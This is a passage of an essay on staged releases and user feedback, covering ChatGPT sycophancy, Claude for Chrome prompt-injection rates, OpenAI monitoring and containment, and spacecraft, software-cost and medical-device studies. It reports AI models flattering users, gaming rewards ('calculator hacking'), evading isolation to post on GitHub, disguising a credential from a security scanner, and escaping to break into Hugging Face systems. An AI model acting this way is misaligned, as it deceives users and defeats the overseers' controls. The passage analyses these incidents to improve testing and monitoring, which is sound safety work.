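The sycophancy tests were in place within a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives the new default model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good result on a similar test was partly to be expected. The early A/B tests are more persuasive. OpenAI graded a random sample of replies and found sycophancy 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying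 ones. This was a much better use of an A/B test than in April, because it measured the model's behavior rather than whether people enjoyed it.

Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found an improvement when they compared the two models that October. They judged GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

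Many users thought GPT-5 was cold, so OpenAI made it warmer. In its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. It was now testing for sycophancy even after a small change of tone. Some people still wanted GPT-4o, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that a few tried to build their own versions when OpenAI was withdrawing the model in February 2026.

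OpenAI has since broadened its testing from flattery to the possible consequences of flattery. For an October 2025 update, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added a test for emotional reliance (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*). By May 2026 it was also checking A/B-style online experiments for bad responses about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026).

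It is harder to tell whether poor results can now stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August 2026 models, describes a conflict much like that of April 2025. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for one of the new ones. Online experiments showed no such increase, and OpenAI released the model while promising to monitor it and investigate why the results differed. The decision was better founded than the one in 2025 because the online experiments measured harmful replies rather than approval, but OpenAI again released a model despite a warning from one kind of test when results from live users were reassuring.

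The same card has no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well still test for it, but outsiders can't track its sycophancy scores from GPT-5 to the newest models. There is also little evidence of the promised alpha phase. The sections on sycophancy and mental health in these system cards describe simulations and experiments with live users, but no trial with volunteers who knew they were testing something.

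The commercial pressure behind the original decision hasn't gone away. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Whether another trial would have found the fault

Running the same A/B test for longer would probably not have helped, and a larger test would have made OpenAI even more confident that people liked the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the number of people who return is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and it had favoured the faulty version. At Meta, too, people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot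 in the second week.

A month-long trial that measured users' wellbeing might have been more useful. OpenAI and MIT had run a similar trial in late 2024, with 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may also turn to a chatbot more. To judge an update, OpenAI would have had to assign people at random to the old or new version and compare the two groups' wellbeing. This would have been inconvenient but possible, since major updates came only every two or three months.

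The April fault was blatant enough to find with much less effort. If the new version flattered people in one reply out of ten, a reader who knew what to look for would have had a 95% chance of seeing it in 29 randomly chosen replies. OpenAI could have taken those replies from the A/B test it was already running, or given the new model questions from past conversations and graded the answers before any user saw them. By April 2026, OpenAI was using a sample that resembled real traffic to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content.

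An alpha test would probably have caught the flattery too, because people who disliked it would have had somewhere to say so. In an ordinary A/B test, a user can click thumbs-down but can't easily explain why, and usually doesn't know that other people are getting different answers. After the release, users could compare their conversations in public.

All of these trials would be worse at finding a model that flatters only the few people who respond to it. If 2% of users were affected, as in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a reviewer would need conversations from about 150 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. Alpha testers may include a smaller share of such users, since people who volunteer to criticise a chatbot are probably not the most inclined to believe it. To find this kind of fault, OpenAI would have to look specifically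 at conversations with vulnerable people, including those who seem happiest with the answers.

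## Limited releases of language models and AI agents

OpenAI's April 2025 update of ChatGPT went from a small trial to every user in two days. A staged release puts more steps in between. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Developers can't foresee some harms, however well they test.
2. A small release exposes those harms.
3. So few people use the system at first that the damage stays small.
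4. Developers fix what they find before more people get access.

The fourth premise can fail even when the others hold. ERAM's first two sites exposed many faults, yet for over a year the FAA kept planning to add more sites. The second and third premises are also in tension, because a restriction that protects the first users may prevent them from encountering the problems the developer needs to know about.

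### GPT-2 and Bing chat

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could continue English text plausibly, in stages in 2019. The company feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August. A few research groups studied the bigger versions before the public had them. Researchers at Cornell found that readers thought much of the output credible, and a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could adapt the model to write extremist propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

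People knew more about GPT-2 by the final stage of its release, but OpenAI had not fixed anything in the model between stages, so the episode is little help in judging whether fixes arrive in time. OpenAI also didn't fully control the schedule, because two recent Brown University graduates published their own reconstruction of the full-size model in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original.

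Microsoft's Bing chat supports the argument better. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview to people on a waiting list, which more than a million joined in two days. Within about ten days users had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and it had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft said it had not fully expected people to chat for entertainment, and that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. The company limited conversations to five exchanges, relaxed the limit a little within days, and dropped the waiting list in May.

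A tester who asked only three questions about holidays would not have seen the problem. Ratings would not have revealed it either, since 71% of those on Bing's answers in the first week were thumbs-up. There was an earlier chance to catch it in November 2022, when a user in a trial of a previous version complained on a Microsoft forum about similar hostility.

### A browser agent with 1,000 users

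In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a browser extension called Claude for Chrome. The extension was an AI agent, a model that takes actions as well as answering questions, and it could read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user.

The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which a malicious email, posing as a security notice, got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. Anthropic ran 123 such test cases covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new defences and 11.2% afterwards. In a separate test of four types of attack specific to browsers, including one that used form fields people can't see, the rate fell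 from 35.7% to zero.

These figures come from red-teaming of an experimental autonomous mode, in which testers played the attacker. Anthropic published them when it announced the pilot, and pilot users did not contribute to them. By default, the extension asked users before it bought or published anything or shared personal data, so ordinary users had more protection, as long as they read the requests. Willison still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such a tool was a good idea without completely reliable protection.

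Red-teaming can't settle that dispute, because the harm depends on how often people meet an attack:

harmful actions = users × attacks each user meets × share of attacks that succeed

Suppose each user encounters one attack a month. With 1,000 users and an attack success rate of 11.2%, there would be 112 harmful actions a month. With a million users, the success rate would have to fall to 0.0112% to keep the total at 112. A larger user base is also a more attractive target, so attacks per user would probably rise. Limiting the release to 1,000 people therefore reduced harm much more than halving the success rate did.

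Ordinary users could teach Anthropic something about the middle term in the formula. The company acknowledged that internal tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. But it asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical material, and blocked Claude from financial sites. These precautions were prudent, but they meant that the pilot could reveal little about attacks on bank accounts, where a thief has most to gain. Users also can't report hidden text they don't see, unless the agent then does something odd, so Anthropic would have had to find many of the attacks by monitoring.

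By the full release in 2026, Anthropic was training its models on a growing library of successful attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* names automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use as the library's sources. It doesn't give the share from each source or list what the first 1,000 users found, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the pilot contributed.

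An evaluation from the pilot had become too easy because none of its attacks succeeded against the newest models. Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Attacks | Claude model and safeguards | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot version, without the new defences | 23.6% |
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot version, with them | 11.2% |
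| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, no extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, with the 2026 safeguards | 0% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Fable 5, with the 2026 safeguards | 0.3% |

The improvement from the third row to the last two is large, but the third row is also a reason for caution about the fourth premise. In November 2025 Anthropic launched an updated extension and reported significant progress against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. That month's best safeguards later failed against one in six of the stronger attacks that reached the model. People who used the extension in the meantime had less protection than the progress on known attacks suggested, and the zero in the table could also overstate protection.

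The full release also changed which actions the agent takes without asking the user. Claude now approves actions it judges safe, and a classifier, a smaller program that sorts safe actions from unsafe ones, checks them against the user's request. In its advice to users, Anthropic gives another attack success rate, below 0.08%, for a combination of known techniques used against Opus 4.8. Each rate depends on who wrote the attacks, and none measures the chance that a given user will be harmed.

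### A long-running model and its first users

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discloses more about what a limited release exposed. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of its staff use it under monitoring.

The trouble arose because the model often kept looking for a way around security restrictions, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case OpenAI had told it to post a result only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolation and posted the result on GitHub. In another case it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised a login credential so that a security scanner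 would not recognise it, telling the user why it was doing so.

OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable by itself. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions on long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it. The user then looks at what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. (Nurses at Wisconsin overrode most of their pumps' alerts, so the rate of false alarms matters here too.)

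Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

OpenAI is the only source for this account, but a company has little reason to invent such failures. The account supports most of the argument for staging. It supports the first premise least, because the posting on GitHub happened during an internal evaluation rather than in daily work. OpenAI also concluded that tests should be about as long as real tasks. Longer tests could probably have caught some of these failures before staff had access, much as better laboratory tests could have caught some of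 ERAM's.

The third premise also looks weaker for agents than for chatbots. OpenAI closed the GitHub posting quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and a series of later record-breaking entries cited it. The leaked method was a harmless improvement in how to train a small model. If it had been dangerous, restricting the model to a few employees would not have helped, because anyone on the internet could read the result.

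### What staff use can reveal

In November 2026, OpenAI published a procedure that requires one safety review before staff use a model and another before its public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass each review. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes each stage. During research, the model is cut off from the internet because OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself.

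When a model moves to staff use, it gains access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before this move, the company tests for particular failures, such as evading security limits, and replays records of past work in Codex, its programming tool. During staff use, it monitors everything the model produces, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. For its most capable models, it reviews the monitors' warnings from this stage as it prepares the public release.

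Employees make good first users for some purposes. They give the model long, difficult tasks with real permissions, which a short test can't easily imitate, and many of them can tell when a piece of code is wrong. They can also talk directly to the person who trained the model. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update that the scored checks had not detected.

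Testing a model on employees is much less useful for finding out what happens to a lonely teenager, a clinic with a poor connection or someone who believes whatever the chatbot tells them. Few employees will seriously try to commit fraud with the model. The FDA's warning about testing a device on the manufacturer's own employees also applies here. OpenAI's disclosure policy may make it easier for employees to speak up, since any employee can propose that the company publish an incident. If people disagree about publication, an internal group of leaders decides.

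A review is useful only if it can stop or delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over the control of OpenAI, reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". It had asked for more information on many other occasions. The quoted testimony doesn't connect either request with anything that staff had noticed, so it is evidence that the reviewers have some power, but not that they use it in response to operators.

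### Replaying old conversations

The first users of any limited release are unrepresentative because they volunteer, pay for an expensive plan or work for the developer. Developers can address this by widening access gradually and deliberately recruiting the kinds of people who are missing. They can also test the new model on prompts that a much broader public has already written.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simulated deployment. They took past conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looked for new ones. After release, the team ran the same graders on real replies to see how well the simulation had predicted misbehaviour.

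The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Where the frequency of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got it right in 7, about what guessing would achieve. The simulation did less well against a forecast of no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it came closer to the true rate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories overall, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed most.

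The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. With those removed, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may fix much of the problem. The team also found that this kind of audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

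The tests drew on a broad public but left out business customers, programmers who build on the model, Codex users, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. They also simulated only one reply at a time, so they couldn't show how the user would react. If flattery gradually changed someone's beliefs over three months, the tests would show only a series of separate replies. The questions came from conversations with an older model, so they don't include what people will ask for when a new model can do something no earlier one could.

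OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests. Outside researchers can also use the method without a developer's private records, because forecasts based on a public collection of chatbot conversations were weaker but still informative.

A simulation that included long conversations might well have exposed Bing chat's hostile replies before anyone joined the waiting list. It would have helped less with Claude for Chrome, because attackers adapt to the new system and the records don't include their next attack.

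### Harms that a small release misses

A release to 1,000 users will probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Slow harms are even harder to detect, because a month-long release stage cannot show what happens after a year. Developers can keep some willing users on the old version for comparison and continue monitoring after the full release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. But by then the new version is in general use, so staging mostly fails to limit how many people are exposed to rare and slow harms.

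Misuse stays hidden for a different reason. A fraudster who gets useful help from a model doesn't file a complaint, so the developer has to look for misuse, and the lack of strong evidence of it in GPT-2's case is less reassuring than it sounds. 日本時事新聞 reports that after a public release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for users involved in cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. The agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which a safeguard that judges one request at a time can't do.

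Outsiders also find flaws, and they need somewhere to report them. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. The clinics that used the Therac-25 would have benefited from such a centre. Publicly reporting an unrepaired flaw can also help attackers, so software companies usually let the finder publish after a repair or a deadline. A reporting channel won't help with flaws that the people affected enjoy, such as flattery, or can't see, such as hidden text on a web page.

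A developer can repair or roll back a model only while it controls the model. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can keep the old copy and remove its safety training. Before publication, the developer can run the model as an online service and learn from its users. It can also try removing the safety training to estimate what an abuser could achieve, as OpenAI did before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Both steps are worthwhile, but if a harm turns up after publication, the developer cannot repair or withdraw the copies people already have.

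Some harms are so large that nobody should wait to learn from the first one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model as Critical for the first time, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also offers some of its models' strongest abilities in cybersecurity and biology only to vetted specialists. Developers should discover that such a model is dangerous before any limited release, which can then test whether the safeguards work and whether they obstruct legitimate users.

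A model can reach the outside world before its developer chooses to release it. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's research models, which the company had no plans to release, escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". It now trains its frontier models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September another research agent found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

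## What studies of many projects show

People still study STARS, the Therac-25 and GPT-4o's April 2025 update because they went wrong. When controllers correct a display on paper before anyone builds it, there is no inquiry to study. Studies of many systems partly correct for this bias, although most also start from failures, and few record what operators reported or when.

### Where hazards begin

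The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving failed control systems. HSE published the analysis in the first edition of *Out of control* (1995) and kept it in the 2003 edition. Each incident has one primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage of incidents with each cause, and the counts are calculated from those percentages.

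| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design account for 20 of the 34, so most of these hazards existed before anyone used the equipment. This is some reason to ask operators early, but a limited one, because a hazard can begin long before an operator could notice it. For example, the starting value on Abbott's pump was a design decision that a nurse would probably have approved on paper.

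The sample is also small, and HSE used it to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so it probably leans towards preventable failures. Specification errors may also be over-represented because testers usually check a finished system against its specification, and a system that correctly follows a bad specification passes. No test before the original launch could have prevented the seven incidents caused by later changes, and any software that receives regular updates carries the same risk.

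Spacecraft records are fuller because NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) logs problems both in testing and in flight. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined 209 errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. Lutz traced each fault in the code to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the process that had made the mistake likely.

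In about half the cases, the software had the required function but performed it wrongly, mainly because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the errors of that kind. Faults where two components met came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, not within them. Errors that did not threaten safety began in design more often than dangerous ones did. The 209 dangerous errors therefore tended to start earliest, but late testing still found them before they could do harm.

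### What operators found in flight

A spacecraft's operators control it from the ground. At JPL, they file a report whenever it behaves unexpectedly, even if nothing is broken. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied 189 of the most critical reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999.

Engineers changed the flight software in response to 44 of the reports. Eleven of those changes introduced new requirements. Seven of the eleven dealt with rare events, such as a debris cloud that temporarily stopped a spacecraft from determining its position, or the failure of a unit and its backup together, which overflowed a message queue. The other four made the software compensate for hardware, including a damaged solar panel that could not open as planned. Lutz and Mikulski found missing requirements where they had expected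 incorrect ones. They thought thorough hazard analysis would help, but found it hard to see how developers could readily have prevented these changes.

*Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, by Lutz and Mikulski, examines how staff responded to problems in a slightly larger set of 199 reports from the same spacecraft. Two analysts classified each report separately and then resolved their disagreements. The most common remedy was a change to procedures or documents (31%), followed by changes to software on the ground (23%) and on the spacecraft (22%). In 41 cases staff wrote or updated a procedure. In 17 others a suitable procedure existed but the operators had not used it, usually because it had not reached them.

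A new procedure is quick and avoids the risk of altering software on a distant spacecraft, but it works only if operators remember it every time. The FDA ranks instructions and training last among remedies for the same reason. In a later article, Lutz and Mikulski advise projects to put new requirements into the software, because relying on people to avoid a situation is too optimistic when a mistake would have severe consequences.

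Only 18% of the critical problems arose in phases such as launch, landing or entry into orbit, where one might expect most of them. Another 29% were found during system testing, much of it on updates that engineers were preparing after launch. A spacecraft therefore gets something like continuous deployment, with each new version tested before engineers send it up.

Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, compared these flight reports with 463 reports from testing the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Missing requirements were involved in 46 of the 218 test reports that led to changes in flight software (21%), compared with 11 of 44 in flight (25%). These shares are only roughly comparable because the test reports covered problems of every severity and the flight reports covered only critical ones. The kinds of problem differed more. Testing mostly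 exposed awkward timing between components, whereas flight exposed rare events and ageing hardware.

Testers had also filed reports about software that was working correctly. One tester expected a switched-off unit to reject commands, but the unit stored them and carried them out when it restarted. The projects closed 64 test reports without fixing anything, and in 26 of those the same confusion could have recurred in flight. Eight of the critical flight reports were also about correct behaviour that had surprised an operator. Lutz and Mikulski recommend treating such a report as an early sign of a use error rather than dismissing it as a false alarm, because whatever confuses a tester may later confuse an operator during a flight.

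These studies come from one laboratory, and three of the seven spacecraft produced three-quarters of the critical reports. The spacecraft's operators are unusually expert and have a form for recording surprises, which the nurses and radiotherapy staff in earlier cases mostly lacked. These operators still kept finding missing requirements years after launch, so a hospital or an AI company should probably expect to as well.

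### Whether late fixes cost more

Many software engineers believe that a mistake costs far more to fix late than early, often a hundred times more. The figure goes back to Barry Boehm, who published a cost curve in 1976 and expanded it in a 1981 book, using data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the claim through later writing and found that nearly every citation led back to that book or related work. A 2004 NASA paper listed nine sources for the rising cost, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

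Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The team calculated the time per defect by dividing all the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it found. This tends to exaggerate the time per defect for slow tests that find few defects, so it should have made late fixes look time-consuming.

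| When developers removed a defect in the requirements | Median time | Time for the slowest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Test of a single unit | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

The data show no increase close to a hundredfold. Across all the phases, only one comparison passed the team's statistical tests, a threefold rise in removal time for mistakes made in planning and removed in unit testing. But the tests were strict and the times varied enormously, so the data do not show that delay has no effect. Requirements defects took roughly two to three times as long to remove in the last two kinds of test as in the first review. That difference could be chance or a modest effect that this method was unlikely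 to confirm.

Most of the projects were unlike STARS or a radiotherapy machine. Nineteen were in aviation and fifteen in medical devices, together about a fifth of the total, and the rest included banking systems, shopping sites and design tools. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method with regular reviews and a trained coach, and teams that choose it are probably more disciplined than most. The groups of similar projects were too small to analyse separately, so it is not known whether the aviation and medical ones behaved differently. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the old rule may still hold for high-assurance software and complicated architectures.

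The study also lacks the comparison that matters most for operator feedback. Its logs include acceptance tests with users, but too few requirements defects were removed at that stage to report how long they took to fix. It has no data from after delivery and doesn't account for how serious each defect was. It measures programmers' time, which doesn't include the work of repeating a validation test, retraining nurses or replacing pumps in thousands of hospitals.

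Evidence from large projects is mixed. IBM and Toshiba staff told a workshop that defects in their large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, though nobody published the underlying data. But Menzies and colleagues cite a missile defence system with a million lines of safety-critical code, where the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm credited its developers with removing the risks in the architecture first.

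Architecture probably explains much of the disagreement. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the basic design of an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to change late, while its radar displays can go through many versions if the connections between components are well defined. STARS was also a radar display, but its tightly coupled code made it hard to change. A developer who expects operators to find faults late can therefore prepare by keeping the parts that operators see easy to change.

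Cheap repairs would weaken the financial case for early feedback more than the safety case. Even if a fix takes ten minutes no matter when it is made, people remain exposed to a hazard in a released system until somebody finds it and installs the fix.

### When involving users does not help

It is hard to tell from comparing projects whether involving users makes a project more successful, because good managers may both involve users and succeed for other reasons, as with ASDE-X. The answer also depends on what counts as success, since GPT-4o's April update succeeded if the measure is whether users are satisfied and come back.

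Railway control rooms provide some evidence closer to safety. *Do End Users Really Have a Place in the Design Arena* (Dell, Crawford and colleagues, 2017) studied how controllers took part in introducing new traffic management systems. Almost all the participants agreed that users' input matters to the success of new technology, though perhaps controllers could be expected to think so. The more useful finding, drawn from their experience, was that big projects made too little use of controllers and that some kinds of involvement actively hindered the introduction of a system.

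User involvement can fail in several ways, and a study that records only whether users took part would not distinguish between them. A developer may consult people after making the important decisions, as the FAA did when it let STARS controllers advise but not decide. Such consultation takes time and changes little, and the controllers may be less willing to help on the next project. It harms safety more if managers then treat the consultation as proof that users approved the design.

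Unrepresentative users, such as the supervisors on Westrum's console teams, cause a different problem. Developers may act on what these users say and produce a design that suits them but can be worse for the people who will use it at a busy centre. The developers may also be more confident in that design than if they had asked nobody, and more meetings with the same group won't correct this.

Attachment to the old system is harder to judge, because a preference for familiar equipment can reflect a real hazard in the new design, as in the dispute over reordering the Abbott pump's settings. Developers can distinguish the two by letting experienced operators use the new design long enough to learn it, then checking whether they still make errors. If they do, the complaint deserves attention, even if the operator only proposes bringing back the old knobs.

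### Recalls of AI medical devices

The broadest data on AI come from American medical devices. Most AI devices reach the market through FDA's 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a device already on sale and does not require a prospective trial in people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched all 950 AI devices on FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024.

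They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of those studied. Each pairing of a recall with a device counted as an event, so one device could account for many. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 events, and delay or loss of function caused 44.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices' first recalls were also concentrated early. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two after that. The first year of use is therefore when a manufacturer most needs to listen to operators, and when limiting release to a few hospitals would protect the most patients.

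Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, meaning a test of the device on patients or their stored data. Devices without it had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those tested on stored data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. These numbers are small, but they show no visible advantage of a prospective trial over stored data. The study therefore supports testing a device on patients' data more strongly than it supports trying the device with doctors and nurses at work.

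Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, a stronger association than the one with missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press for faster launches. The association could also arise because these companies sell more devices, so more operators could find a fault. The analysis adjusted for the year of clearance and the medical specialty but not for sales. A recall can also reflect close monitoring, and a device with no recalls may have few users or poor reporting.

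The figures also omit software updates that nobody labelled as recalls, though manufacturers may well repair AI products this way, and devices cleared after 2022 had little time to show faults. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the numbers. Detecting a fault did not always lead to a prompt resolution. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls remained open, 20 of them after more than three years.

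Data published in 2026 make the link between validation and recalls look less certain. Of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024, 43 had a recall, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Devices with no information on clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Incorrect use had a larger estimated association with recalls, at 3.33 times the rate (plausible range 0.97 to 10.71). It is also the problem that tests on stored scans are least able to reveal, because nobody operates the device during them.
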